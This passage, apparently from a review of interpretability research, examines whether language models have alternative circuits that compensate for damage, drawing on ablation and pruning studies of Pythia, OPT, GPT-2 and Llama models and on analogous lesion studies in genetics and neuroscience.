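If degeneracy increases with size, equal damage should impair a large model less than a small one, because more of its remaining parts can perform the functions of the lost ones. Gupta and colleagues tested this on the IOI task in six Pythia models and found the opposite. The three smallest models compensated for all of the damage, while the three largest compensated for less than half of it. Yet engineers who shrink models by deleting heads, layers or weights often report that larger models tolerate the loss better.

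### Accounting for the damage

Gupta and colleagues zeroed retrieval heads, which attend to the right name and raise its score, and traced the effect on the logit difference with the identity

*H* = *D* − *R* − *B* − *N*.

The deficit *D* is the removed heads' direct contribution to the logit difference, so the logit difference would fall by *D* if no other part responded. The harm *H* is how far it actually falls. The release *R* comes from copy-suppression heads, which suppress the right name less once its signal weakens. The backup response *B* is the net change in the direct contributions of all the remaining heads and MLP layers, including the surviving retrieval heads. *N* is the effect of the final normalization. Any of these three responses can be negative and add to the harm. Their sum is *D* − *H*, which is self-repair as Rushing and Nanda define it.

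In GPT-2 XL, for example, removing the ten strongest retrieval heads triggered 0.97 logits of repair. Of this, 0.32 came from release, 0.51 from the backup response, and the remaining 0.14 from normalization.

### The same deficit in small and large models

The ten strongest heads contribute 1.3 logits in one Pythia model and 3.7 in another, so removing ten heads from each would not do equal damage. Gupta and colleagues therefore compared the models at the same deficit, *D* = 0.5 logits. They estimated the harm at that point by linear interpolation between neighbouring steps in each model's series of ablations. The smallest and largest models start from almost the same logit difference (4.31 and 4.32), so the deficit is about 12% of the starting value in both.

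Pythia-410M lost 0.5 logits and recovered about 0.55, ending 0.05 above its starting point. Pythia-12B also lost 0.5 logits but recovered only about 0.12, ending 0.38 below its starting point.

Most of the difference comes from release, which offset about 73% of the deficit in the 410M model and little more than 10% in the 12B model. The copy-suppression heads subtract about 1.1 logits, or 25% of the logit difference, in the intact 410M model, but only 0.2 logits, or 5%, in the 12B model. These heads can restore no more than they were subtracting unless they start to promote the right name. Much of the small model's advantage therefore comes from weaker opposition rather than degeneracy, and is not evidence of how many alternatives the model has.

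Gupta and colleagues suggest that small models overshoot in earlier layers and correct for it in later ones. They applied the model's final step to the residual stream after each layer, which gives a rough reading of the prediction so far. In the four smaller models, the right name's lead over the wrong name peaked before the last layer and then shrank, while in the two largest it was highest at the end. A model that does not overshoot would need less suppression and so have less suppression to release. But the overshoot disappeared in all six models when the researchers compared the right name with the average of all other tokens instead, so the explanation depends on the choice of score.

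A separate test on 2,000 new prompts measured the backup response, with a deficit of about 0.8 logits. The table gives the results in logits. The "attention response" is the part of *B* that comes from heads, and the last two columns cover the heads whose responses helped most.

| Model | Deficit | Release | Attention response | Harm | Responding heads | Extra harm if blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
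| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.07 | 9 | 0.15 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.23 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | −0.03 | 14 | 0.38 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 19 | 0.84 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.56 | 32 | 0.11 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 34 | 0.30 |

After release, other attention heads repaired about 80% of the remaining deficit in the 410M model and about 9% in the 12B model. The gap is smaller as a share of the whole deficit (21% against 8%), because release had already repaired most of the small model's deficit.

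The decline is not smooth across the intermediate sizes. The 1B and 1.4B models had almost no release and recovered entirely through other heads. The attention response then dropped from 0.75 logits at 1.4B to 0.09 at 2.8B and hardly changed at larger sizes. Pythia 2.8B also has 32 layers, compared with 24 in the 1.4B model, and many more heads. With one trained model at each size, the results look more like two groups than a trend, and the groups may differ because of something other than parameter count.

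### Protection spread over many heads

A model can have a small net response and still have many backups. For each model, Gupta and colleagues picked the smallest set of heads that supplied 90% of the helpful attention response. This set contained one head in the 1B model and 34 in the 12B model. They then repeated the ablation while holding those heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that the heads could not respond.

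In the 12B model, blocking the 34 heads raised the harm from 0.58 to 0.88 logits, slightly more than the deficit itself. These heads were therefore reducing the harm by about 0.30 logits, although the net response of all the heads was only 0.07. Gupta and colleagues suggest that when more heads respond, some of them cancel part of the benefit, but they have not tested this. Blocking a head also changes what later parts of the model receive, and the net response does not include that effect.

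By this measure, protection does not decline with model size. Blocking the responders caused a loss of 0.15 logits at 410M, 0.84 at 2.8B and 0.30 at 12B. The response is also not clearly more spread out in large models, because the 34 responding heads in the 12B model are 2.4% of its heads and the nine in the 410M model are 2.3%. Larger Pythia models repair less of the damage, but this does not show that they have fewer backups.

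Blocking only one group of responders may also fail to reveal protection that another group can supply. In the 1B model, holding the single backup head fixed caused a loss of only 0.10 logits. Holding both it and the copy-suppression heads fixed caused a loss of 1.04 logits, which eliminated all of the repair.

### Other models and other damage

Release followed the same pattern in four models from Meta's OPT family, which have 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. When the deficit was 0.5 logits, the share of it that remained after release rose with model size, and in the largest model the remaining deficit was slightly larger than the original.

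Gupta and colleagues also damaged retrieval heads by quantization, which stores weights at lower precision to save memory. With 4-bit weights, the unrepaired share of the deficit rose from 55% in Pythia-410M to 91% in Pythia-12B, with some variation in between. In OPT it rose from 41% to 98%. Pythia-410M had fully repaired a similar deficit after an ablation, so the kind of damage seems to matter about as much as the size of the model. A quantized head still sends a distorted signal, which later parts of the model may handle less well than no signal.

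These results come from a single task with 30 sentence templates and models with no more than 12 billion parameters. Zero ablation also doesn't control what Ahmad and colleagues call the dose, so two models can have the same deficit at the output even though the ablation disturbed the inputs to later parts by very different amounts.

The harm was also small in absolute terms. A fall of 0.38 logits lowers Pythia-12B's odds in favour of the right name from about 75:1 to about 51:1. "Brittle", the paper's word for larger models, is too strong for an effect this small.

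### Deleting heads, layers and weights

Pruning means removing parts of a trained model so that it takes fewer resources to run. In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022) pruned OPT-66B, which has 4,608 attention heads, and tested it on 14 tasks such as answering science questions. They scored each head by how sensitive the model's loss was to its output, then removed heads 10% at a time, starting with the least important. Average accuracy hardly changed until about 70% of the heads were gone, but only about 20% of the MLP layers could be removed with so little effect. Removing heads and MLP layers together in these proportions lowered accuracy by 5 percentage points when the prompt contained no worked examples.

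This result mainly shows that the model depends mostly on a minority of its heads, though it is sometimes cited as evidence of redundancy. Bansal and colleagues removed the least important heads first, so the important ones remained. They also tested only one model size. Moreover, a head can be dispensable without having a substitute. *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* makes this point about heads that attend only to the start of the text. These heads add almost nothing to the residual stream, so removing them has almost no effect, and the paper calls them dormant rather than redundant.

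In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models of different sizes. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, though deleting the first layer was catastrophic. Otherwise, models with more layers were more robust, but deleting one layer also removes a smaller share of a deeper model, 2% of the layers in GPT-2 XL compared with 8% in GPT-2 small.

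Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, avoided this problem by comparing models at the same fraction of layers removed. They deleted the block of layers whose output was most similar to its input, then briefly retrained the model to reduce the mismatch between the layers on either side. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Llama 2 models withstood the loss of 45% to 55% of their layers. The limit was about 35% for Mistral 7B, 25% for Phi-2 and 20% for the Qwen models. Larger and deeper models were broadly more robust, but the limits differ more between families than one would expect if size were the main cause.

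Gromov and colleagues suggest a cause other than backups. Developers may have trained the smaller models on more text relative to their size, which would leave fewer parameters idle. Where a model applies normalization also affects how well it withstands damage. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compared two 80-layer models and found that deleting early layers did more damage in the one designed to make better use of its depth. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) found that even within one model, which layers appear redundant depends on the data and objective used to choose them.

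Finer pruning gives mixed results. In *Your Transformer Is Secretly Elastic*, Simoncini, Varghese and colleagues (2026) learned which heads and MLP neurons mattered least in each model, then removed them. When they cut half of the computation, accuracy fell by 33.2% in the smallest model of one image-model family and by 5.3% in the largest. Qwen3 models that turn text into vectors for search showed no such trend. With 60% of the computation removed, they lost 18.0 points at 0.6 billion parameters, 19.5 at 4 billion and 15.7 at 8 billion. *Reduced Matrix Multiplication* (2026), which skips part of each calculation instead of deleting fixed components, reports that larger language models often tolerate this better, though the result varies by model family and task.

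When individual weights are removed, the trend can even reverse, depending on the method. *SparseGPT* (2023) introduced a method that removes weights while adjusting the others to compensate, and larger models lost less performance under it. When the smallest weights were simply removed, larger models generally got worse faster. OPT-175B could lose about 60% of its weights by the first method, but at most 10% by the second, before its performance suffered noticeably.

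### Losing any part and losing a particular part

A simple calculation shows how a larger model can look tougher without having any backups. Suppose that *n* of a model's *N* heads contribute equally to a logit difference *L*, the other heads contribute nothing, and no part responds to damage. The average loss is then as follows:

- Removing one random head costs *L*/*N*, which shrinks as the model grows.
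- Removing a random fraction *f* of the heads costs *fL*, whatever the size of the model.
- Removing the least useful heads first costs nothing until a fraction 1 − *n*/*N* has gone. If *n* is 100, that is 75% of the heads in a model with 400 and 95% in a model with 2,000.
- Removing the *n* heads themselves costs all of *L* at any size.

The larger model does better on the first and third tests only because it has more heads that the task does not use. Finding evidence of alternatives requires damaging the parts that carry the behaviour. Removing a fixed fraction at random is the fairest of the general tests, and it is much harsher than pruning by importance. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026), GPT-2 XL kept its performance when the researchers removed heads they had identified as redundant, but removing random heads raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from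 10 to 147.

Very large models can also be badly damaged by the loss of a few units. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched 21 models for small sets of units, mostly in the outputs of MLP layers, whose removal raised perplexity at least tenfold. The sets they found had between 3 and 45 units. In the Qwen2.5 family, the set sizes were 3, 11, 5, 10, 4, 45 and 3, in order from the 0.5-billion-parameter model to the 72-billion-parameter one. The search adds units in a fixed order of importance, so even smaller sets may exist. Masking up to 1,000 random units in three models with about 70 billion parameters did far less damage.

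These units support language processing in general, so they are not a circuit for one behaviour, but they partly compensate for one another's loss. When Qin and colleagues asked a 70-billion-parameter model for the capital of France, the probability of "Paris" was 0.74 with one of its three critical units masked, 0.46 with two masked and 0.000005 with all three masked. One would expect damage to grow this abruptly when parts have alternatives, yet larger models did not need more units removed before they collapsed.

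General scores can hide the loss of a circuit. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, pruned GPT-2 small, where the IOI circuit is known. When they removed the 30% of heads with the smallest query weights, perplexity on simple stories rose from 11.5 to 23.4, the smallest increase among the four pruning methods they tried at that level. But this removed ten of the circuit's 26 heads, and accuracy on the IOI task fell from 94.8% to 51.4%, about the level of guessing. When they removed 30% of the MLP neurons instead, all 26 heads remained, but the name movers now attended to the wrong name and accuracy fell to 17.7%, so a circuit can evidently also fail because of damage elsewhere.

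The same gap appears in models with billions of parameters when the tests include reasoning. Gromov and colleagues found that Llama 2 70B kept its MMLU score with a large share of its layers removed, but its scores on school mathematics and common-sense reasoning started to fall with any pruning. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) deleted layers one at a time from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Some deletions sharply reduced scores in mathematics and programming, while summarization mostly held steady. In Llama 3.1 8B, some made the model worse at sums as simple as (7 + 5) − 6, even when it only had to produce the first token of the answer. After losing a quarter of its layers and being retrained on answers it had generated before pruning, the model recovered about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice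 tests but only 63% on tasks that required a written solution.

In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026), removing the neurons most specific to a task made models nearly fail at about 5% removal and collapse completely near 10%. Removing neurons associated with other material caused only a gradual decline, even at 35%.

Gupta and colleagues compared random and targeted removal within one model family, Pythia. They removed half of the eligible heads from each model, choosing some sets at random and others to include as many of the top ten retrieval heads as possible. After targeted removal, the rest of the network repaired some of the damage, but less of it in larger models. After random removal, repair stayed around zero and showed no consistent trend with model size.

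## Several circuits for one behaviour

Recovery after an ablation is only indirect evidence that a model contains different sets of parts that can do the same job, because much of the recovery comes from weaker opposition by other parts. A more direct approach is to search one model for several circuits that produce the same behaviour.

The usual search methods would not reveal a second circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that they average each part's importance over all the examples of a task and return a single circuit. If a model handled half the examples one way and half another, that circuit would blend the two.

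### Circuits with almost nothing in common

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) avoided this limit by studying a network small enough to list every possible circuit. The network computed exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. When run on their own, 85 circuits gave the right answer every time. On average, each of these fitted 535.8 different arrangements of logic gates. However, circuits that differ by one connection count separately, so the network may have had fewer than 85 distinct ways of computing XOR.

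Chen, Jin and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 on the IOI task (*All Circuits Lead to Rome*, 2026). Their search adjusts a set of connections until it can do the task with all the others set to zero. It penalizes large circuits and, on later runs, connections that an earlier run selected. Two of the resulting circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, out of about 32,500. They shared only 96, yet each favoured the right name 100% of the time. As the researchers collected more circuits, up to 20, the set of connections common to all of them kept shrinking.

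Chen and colleagues argue that these circuits are not backups, because each supports the task in the intact model, but their own figures cast doubt on this. Deleting the first circuit from the full model left 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections in place, along with about 30,000 others. If the second circuit were a working alternative, the model should still do the task, but its accuracy fell to 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. Some of the 96 connections the circuits share may be essential, since the overlap is about twice what chance would produce, or the rest of the model may interfere with the second circuit once the first is missing.

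The search may also construct a circuit that the model does not normally use. One of the circuits in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* has three connections, but the mechanism Wang and colleagues described needs at least five to link its three main groups of heads to the input, to one another and to the output. The smaller circuit presumably gets the right answer some other way.

### Circuits that work on each other's inputs

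Makou and colleagues also found many different circuits for one task, but they interpret them as versions of a single mechanism. They searched five Pythia models for the circuit that copies a word from earlier in a random sequence. They tested words from four bands of frequency in the training data, and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. Using three sets of sequences for each condition in each model, they found 75 circuits.

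In the 1.4B model, circuits from different bands had an average overlap (the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either) of 0.37. Circuits from the same band had an overlap of only 0.39, so most of the difference between circuits came from running the search again on new sequences. The low overlap between bands is therefore weak evidence that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

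A transfer test gave stronger evidence against separate mechanisms. The researchers started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those that distinguished one band's circuit from the others. In the 1.4B model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by 73.3 points on the other bands, while adding the same number of random connections raised it by one point. The gain on the other bands was 97% of the gain on the original band, and even in the 70M model it was 81%. Connections that served only rare words should have helped much less with common ones.

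The common connections alone reached only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in the 1.4B model. Adding every connection found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap in every model above 70M. In those models, Makou and colleagues also copied the residual stream at the final position from a run on one band into a run on another. The output switched to the first run's answer at least 94% of the time, so later layers could use the signal whichever band it came from. A second set of 75 circuits, for subject-verb agreement, transferred about as well.

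These differences are easy to miss because researchers often test a circuit with more connections than its definition includes. In edge-level evaluation, as Makou and colleagues call it, only the selected connections carry their normal signal. In source-level evaluation, a part with even one selected connection keeps all its outgoing connections. If the search selects one of a head's 200 outgoing connections, source-level evaluation also restores the other 199. In the 1.4B model, the connections common to all conditions reached 12% accuracy at edge level and about 97% at source level, a gap of 85 points, compared with 22 points in the 70M model. Source-level evaluation can therefore make a circuit look complete when it lacks most of the connections it needs, and can make circuits with different connections look the same.

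Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect separate mechanisms by training small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy a word from the prompt, and after another, it had to ignore the prompt and give a memorized answer. Six of the ten models learned both rules, and separate ablations confirmed that they relied on attention heads for the first and MLP layers for the second. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly between sets of prompts. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, and the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

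However, the two mechanisms in this check do different jobs. Two mechanisms that did the same job would both work on every prompt, so they would pass the transfer test as easily as two descriptions of one mechanism. The test can therefore rule out specialization by word frequency but not degeneracy. Makou and colleagues acknowledge this. They think their results show that the search is unstable and that many circuits fit the same function, but are only consistent with the model having several independent pathways.

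### Alternatives among neurons

Working with single neurons allows a more thorough search, because every subset of a small group can be tested. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, used questions with an intermediate step, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands?" For each question, Yavuz picked 12 MLP neurons and replaced their activity with the activity they had on a simpler question, in this case which country the tower is in. This usually changed the answer, for example from "Paris" to "France". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12. Among the questions where replacing all 12 changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it on their own in 3 of 10 for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B.

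Simple addition could explain much of this, because the neurons' effects came close to adding up. If four neurons each shift the balance by 1 logit and "Paris" leads by 1.5 logits, any two of them will change the answer, and so will the other two. If it leads by 3.5 logits, all four are needed. Yavuz's results fit this pattern. Separate subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions where the right answer led by less than 4 logits, but for only 4 of the 13 where it led by more. However, Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the data. If addition is the explanation, the number of alternative subsets depends on how confident the model is, and no neuron has to take over from another.

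In *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023) use the biologists' term, defining "degenerate knowledge neurons" as sets of neurons that store the same fact. Suppressing part of a set should barely lower the probability of the right answer, while suppressing the whole set should lower it a lot. Chen and colleagues looked only for pairs, to keep the search manageable.

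*Cracking Factual Knowledge* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to groups of any number of strongly interconnected neurons. In GPT-2, suppressing some but not all of a fact's groups lowered the answer's probability by 9% on average, while suppressing all of them lowered it by 56%. In the same test, suppressing all of the pairs that the 2023 method selected lowered the probability by only 0.9%.

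The 2023 paper argues that the neurons it identifies are degenerate in the biologists' sense, not redundant, because each may also store other facts. But its method for finding them tests only one fact at a time, so it would also classify a pair of exact duplicates as degenerate.

Measuring damage by probability can also make one group seem to compensate for the loss of another when it doesn't. Suppose that two groups each add 3 logits to the right answer's lead over its only competitor. The answer then has a probability of 99.8% with both groups, 95.3% with one and 50% with neither. Losing one group seems almost harmless and losing both seems disastrous, although their contributions simply add up. If the right answer starts with a low probability, the opposite distortion can hide real alternatives. Measuring damage by logit differences would avoid both errors.

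### Stable behaviour, changing parts

A network can also change which parts it uses while its behaviour stays much the same. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) followed subject-verb agreement through the training of Pythia-1B and ten versions of Pythia-410M with different random seeds. After "The keys to the cabinet", for example, a model should prefer "are" to "is". The ten smaller models had a median accuracy of 97% by step 2,000 of 143,000 and 92% at the end of training.

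Meanwhile, the circuits kept changing. In Pythia-1B, two heads in layer 15 initially carried the subject's number to the position where the model predicts the verb. By step 18,000, a head in layer 13 had become more important than either. None of the models had the same three leading heads at the end of training as at step 2,000. Many of the relevant neurons in Pythia-1B stayed the same, but they now sent their signal through the new head.

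The circuits also tended to need fewer neurons as training went on, though the decline was uneven. Yao and colleagues counted the neurons needed to account for at least half of the behaviour. In Pythia-1B, this number fell from 42 at step 8,000 to 21 at step 18,000, then returned to 41 at step 50,000. In two of the smaller models, it rose sharply when training became unstable.

These results show that different parts can do the same job at different times, which is more like variation between individuals than a spare pathway within one individual. By the end of training, one of the two early heads in Pythia-1B still carried a weaker version of the signal and the other contributed almost nothing, so training had mostly replaced the old pathway rather than keeping it alongside the new one.

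Circuits can also change after pretraining. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B on several tasks and added up the changes in every connection's importance. Attention circuits changed more than MLP circuits, and circuits changed substantially even on tasks the models had already mastered.

Some of this movement may be noise from the search. In an experiment on removing biological knowledge, the researchers repeated the search on different samples of the same data. The importance rankings had a correlation of 0.96 for MLP circuits but only 0.78 for attention circuits, which also appeared to move more. But another experiment suggests that some of the change was real. On arithmetic, training only the 800 weight matrices in the original circuit worked no better than training 800 random ones. Choosing the matrices from the circuit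 found after an earlier round of fine-tuning worked considerably better.

### Different tasks, similar circuits

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found that circuits for unrelated tasks often differ no more than two circuits for the same task. If circuits identify mechanisms, those for unrelated tasks should differ more. The study covered six tasks, including addition, IOI and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. When circuits were built from attention heads and whole MLP layers, those that one search method found for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit.

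Much of the overlap probably comes from parts that do general work, which are evidence of multifunctionality rather than degeneracy. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 parts belonged to all six circuits. Fourteen were MLP layers and three were attention heads, one of which attended mainly to the start of the text.

Circuits of single MLP neurons were more specific. Circuits for different tasks hardly overlapped, except for two closely related sets of science questions, and ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by 29 points more than ablating another task's circuit. But the neurons that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4% of the circuit for any one example. This could mean that the model uses different neurons for different examples, or that the search selects neurons inconsistently.

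The circuit a search finds can depend more on the search method than on the task. When Li and Subramani applied two methods to the same task, the resulting circuits of heads and MLP layers had an overlap of only 0.23, less than half the overlap that one of those methods gave between different tasks. Both searches used the same model, so finding two dissimilar circuits is poor evidence that a model has two mechanisms.

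### One mechanism or several

Makou and colleagues' search deletes connections one at a time. If either of two connections is enough, the search can delete one but must then keep the other, and a small change in the input can change which one it keeps. Repeated searches would then return different circuits even if the model had only one mechanism. But this explanation assumes the model has some interchangeable connections. The two readings are therefore compatible, since a model with only one mechanism could still have many small alternatives within it.

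The ablations in the same study are evidence against a complete second mechanism. When Makou and colleagues removed any one of the 75 copying circuits from the model, accuracy fell to at most 0.44%. A separate mechanism should have kept it higher. The result does not rule out alternatives that share essential connections with the removed circuit, because the ablation removes those connections too.

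To look for such alternatives, researchers could take two circuits, A and B, and remove only the connections that they do not share:

| Connections removed from the full model | If A and B contain alternatives | If the unshared connections are incidental |
|---|---|---|
| Only in A | Little damage | Little damage |
| Only in B | Little damage | Little damage |
| Both of these sets | Severe damage | Little damage |

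Removing equal numbers of random connections would show whether any damage was specific to the circuits. If only removing both circuits together caused severe damage, that would be good evidence that they are alternatives. Little damage would be less conclusive, because a third circuit could still produce the behaviour. To establish degeneracy rather than redundancy, the researchers would also have to show that the two circuits behave differently on other inputs.

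Makou and colleagues say that only targeted ablation of several circuits could provide evidence specific to degeneracy in the model, and they did not do this in their study. The closest existing experiment removed the name movers in GPT-2 small and then blocked the backup heads, but it tested only one step of one circuit in a small model.

### Alternatives and model size

Makou and colleagues' repeated searches found less consistent circuits in larger models. The average overlap between circuits from the same band fell from 0.79 in the 70M model to 0.39 in the 1.4B model, which they say fits with larger models having more redundant pathways. But the larger model also has far more possible connections, and its circuits use a smaller share of them, so they would overlap less by chance alone.

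Models with similar numbers of possible connections make a fairer comparison. The overlap was 0.59 in Pythia-160M, which has about 11,000 possible connections, and 0.48 in Pythia-1B, which has about 10,000. It was 0.45 in Pythia-410M and 0.39 in Pythia-1.4B, which have equal numbers. The overlap was lower in the larger model of each pair, as it would be if larger models had more alternative circuits. However, the search used a looser threshold for deleting connections in the larger models, which could also have changed the overlap.

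Other evidence for an increase has similar weaknesses. According to Makou and colleagues, Méloux and colleagues found many more valid explanations in larger toy networks. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* gives a theoretical reason to expect the same in language models, because the number of possible circuits multiplies with depth and width. But a larger pool of candidates will contain more circuits that pass a test, whether or not the model has more mechanisms. *Cracking Factual Knowledge* reports that degeneracy rises with the number of parameters, but it compares only GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B, which also differ in design and training data. None of these studies removed alternative circuits together in matched models of several sizes, so none shows that the number of working alternatives increases with scale.

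## What removing a part can show when other parts cover for it

If removing a part changes nothing, the part may still play a role, because other parts can cover for its loss. Geneticists and neuroscientists have faced this problem for much longer than interpretability researchers, and some of their solutions also apply to neural networks.

The basic remedy is to remove parts together as well as separately. Let *d*(*K*) be the damage from removing a set of parts *K*, on a scale from 0 (no loss) to 1 (complete loss). For two parts A and B, the interaction term is the joint damage minus the two separate damages:

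*I*(A, B) = *d*(A and B) − *d*(A) − *d*(B).

| How A and B contribute | Damage without A | Damage without B | Damage without both | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Each supplies half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Both are needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The first row is the case Price and Friston described for two brain areas, where damage impairs function only when it affects both. The interaction term of 1 means that all the impairment comes from losing both together.

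*Methods matter* describes a case from research on eye movements in animals. Two brain areas, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, each connect directly to the motor circuits that move the eyes. An animal that permanently loses one area has only temporary trouble making rapid eye movements, but losing both causes lasting trouble.

Testing pairs is not always enough. If any one of three parts can do the whole job, removing one or two of them does no damage, so every pairwise interaction is 0. The damage appears only when all three are removed.

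### Yeast genes, singly and in pairs

For about 80% of yeast genes, deleting the gene has no obvious effect on cells growing in a rich medium. *The chemical genomic portrait of yeast* (2008) reports 1,144 further tests of how well the deletion strains grew under various chemicals and other stresses. Ninety-seven percent of the deletions measurably affected growth in at least one condition. A single effect in more than a thousand tests, even a small one, was enough for a deletion to count. Still, many genes that looked dispensable were evidently just not needed in the original test. The same could be true of an attention head that looks dispensable when researchers have ablated it on only one task.

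In *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*, Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues (2016) looked for genes that matter only in combination. They built about 23 million double mutants covering 5,416 genes, around 90% of the yeast genome. Cells cannot live without essential genes, so the researchers used mutations that only weakened these genes at the test temperature.

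They compared each double mutant's growth with the growth expected from the two single mutants. The usual convention is to multiply the two effects, so if one mutation reduces growth to 90% of normal and another to 80%, the double mutant is expected to grow at 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. If it grows at only 40%, the interaction is −32 percentage points. The sign is negative because geneticists measure growth instead of damage, so they would also call the interaction in the first row of the table negative.

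Costanzo and colleagues found about 550,000 negative interactions, or roughly one for every 40 double mutants, so a few pairs picked at random would probably include none. But negative interactions tended to connect genes with related functions, so knowing what a gene does can narrow the search for its partners.

A negative interaction does not prove that one gene can replace another. Essential genes had five times as many interactions as other genes, and about 120,000 interactions linked two essential genes. Neither gene in such a pair can fully replace the other, since the cell dies if it loses either one. Two weakened steps in the same process can do more harm together than their separate effects predict. A positive interaction term in a language model calls for the same caution, especially if the researchers measured damage on a scale that levels off, such as probability.

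### Compensation caused by the method of removal

How researchers disable a gene can determine whether other genes compensate. Cells copy a gene into messenger RNA (mRNA) and use that copy to make a protein. Many laboratory mutations cause the gene to produce faulty mRNA, which the cell destroys. *Genetic compensation triggered by mutant mRNA degradation* (El-Brolosy, Kontarakis and colleagues, 2019) found that this destruction can make related genes more active.

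"Genetic compensation triggered by mutant mRNA degradation" reports that a related gene became more active in mutants of each of six zebrafish genes and four mouse genes. Supplying normal mRNA did not stop this response in the mutants tested, so the missing protein was not the trigger. Disabling the machinery that destroys faulty mRNA weakened or eliminated the response. Injecting RNA that breaks down quickly also triggered it in normal zebrafish embryos.

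El-Brolosy and colleagues then deleted whole genes, or the stretches of DNA that start the copying, so that the cells made no mRNA to destroy. The compensation was absent or weaker, and the defects were worse. Zebrafish with a small mutation in the gene *egfl7* looked normal, while those lacking the entire gene had pronounced blood vessel defects. Someone who had studied only the small mutation might have concluded that blood vessels do not need the gene.

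The zebrafish gene *bag3* shows both this problem and the pattern in the first row of the table. According to *Genetic compensation prevents myopathy and heart failure in an in vivo model*, embryos develop normal hearts and muscles when *bag3* is mutated or when researchers block only the related gene *bag2*. Blocking *bag2* in the *bag3* mutants causes severe heart and muscle defects. The mutants make much more *bag2* than normal embryos, and blocking *bag3* without mutating it causes defects straight away. But such compensation does not always occur. *Knockout, Knockdown, and the Schrödinger Paradox*, a review of zebrafish research, notes that it can be present in older fish and absent in younger ones.

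A transformer with fixed weights cannot strengthen a related head in this way. But the method of ablation matters in transformers too, because zeroing a neuron can double or reverse its signal instead of removing it. A finding that a part is irrelevant is therefore more convincing if it holds under several kinds of ablation.

### Effects on distant circuits

The opposite mistake is to assume that a part performs a function because removing it disrupts that function. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) compared temporarily silencing brain areas with permanently destroying them. The researchers trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Earlier work had shown that rats could still do this 5 to 10 days after losing the motor cortex. But when the researchers used a drug to silence part of the motor cortex in five trained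 rats, the skill broke down. They later destroyed the motor cortex of one of these rats, and ten days later it performed as well as before.

The same happened with birdsong. Zebra finches sang normally two days after losing an area called Nif, but silencing Nif with the drug reduced their songs to something like the babbling of young birds. Otchy and colleagues then recorded from HVC, a song area that receives signals from Nif, in four birds with Nif destroyed on one side. Activity in HVC fell sharply, then recovered over several hours, and the songs were normal again by the second day. The birds recovered too quickly, and with too little practice, to have learned the song again. A simulation suggested that neurons in HVC had adjusted to the loss of input.

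Otchy and colleagues call an area "permissive" if a behaviour depends on its activity but gets no essential information from it, and "instructive" if it supplies such information. Nif and the motor cortex seem permissive for these learned skills. An attention head would be permissive if later parts of the network relied only on its average output.

Ablating a head resembles the drug more than the permanent lesion, because the rest of the network has no time to adjust. Researchers could briefly retrain the ablated network to see whether the behaviour returns, but the network might then learn a new way to do the task. Otchy and colleagues could largely exclude that possibility in their animals by withholding practice.

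### Lesions in a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried lesions on the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers that engineers already understand completely. They simulated it transistor by transistor, forced each of its 3,510 transistors permanently on, one at a time, and checked whether three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) still reached their first picture.

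Of these lesions, 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, 186 stopped only one, and 1,565 stopped none. A researcher who knew nothing about the chip might conclude that some of those 186 lesions had hit "Donkey Kong transistors". Jonas and Kording call this reading "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as steps in addition, that the games use differently.

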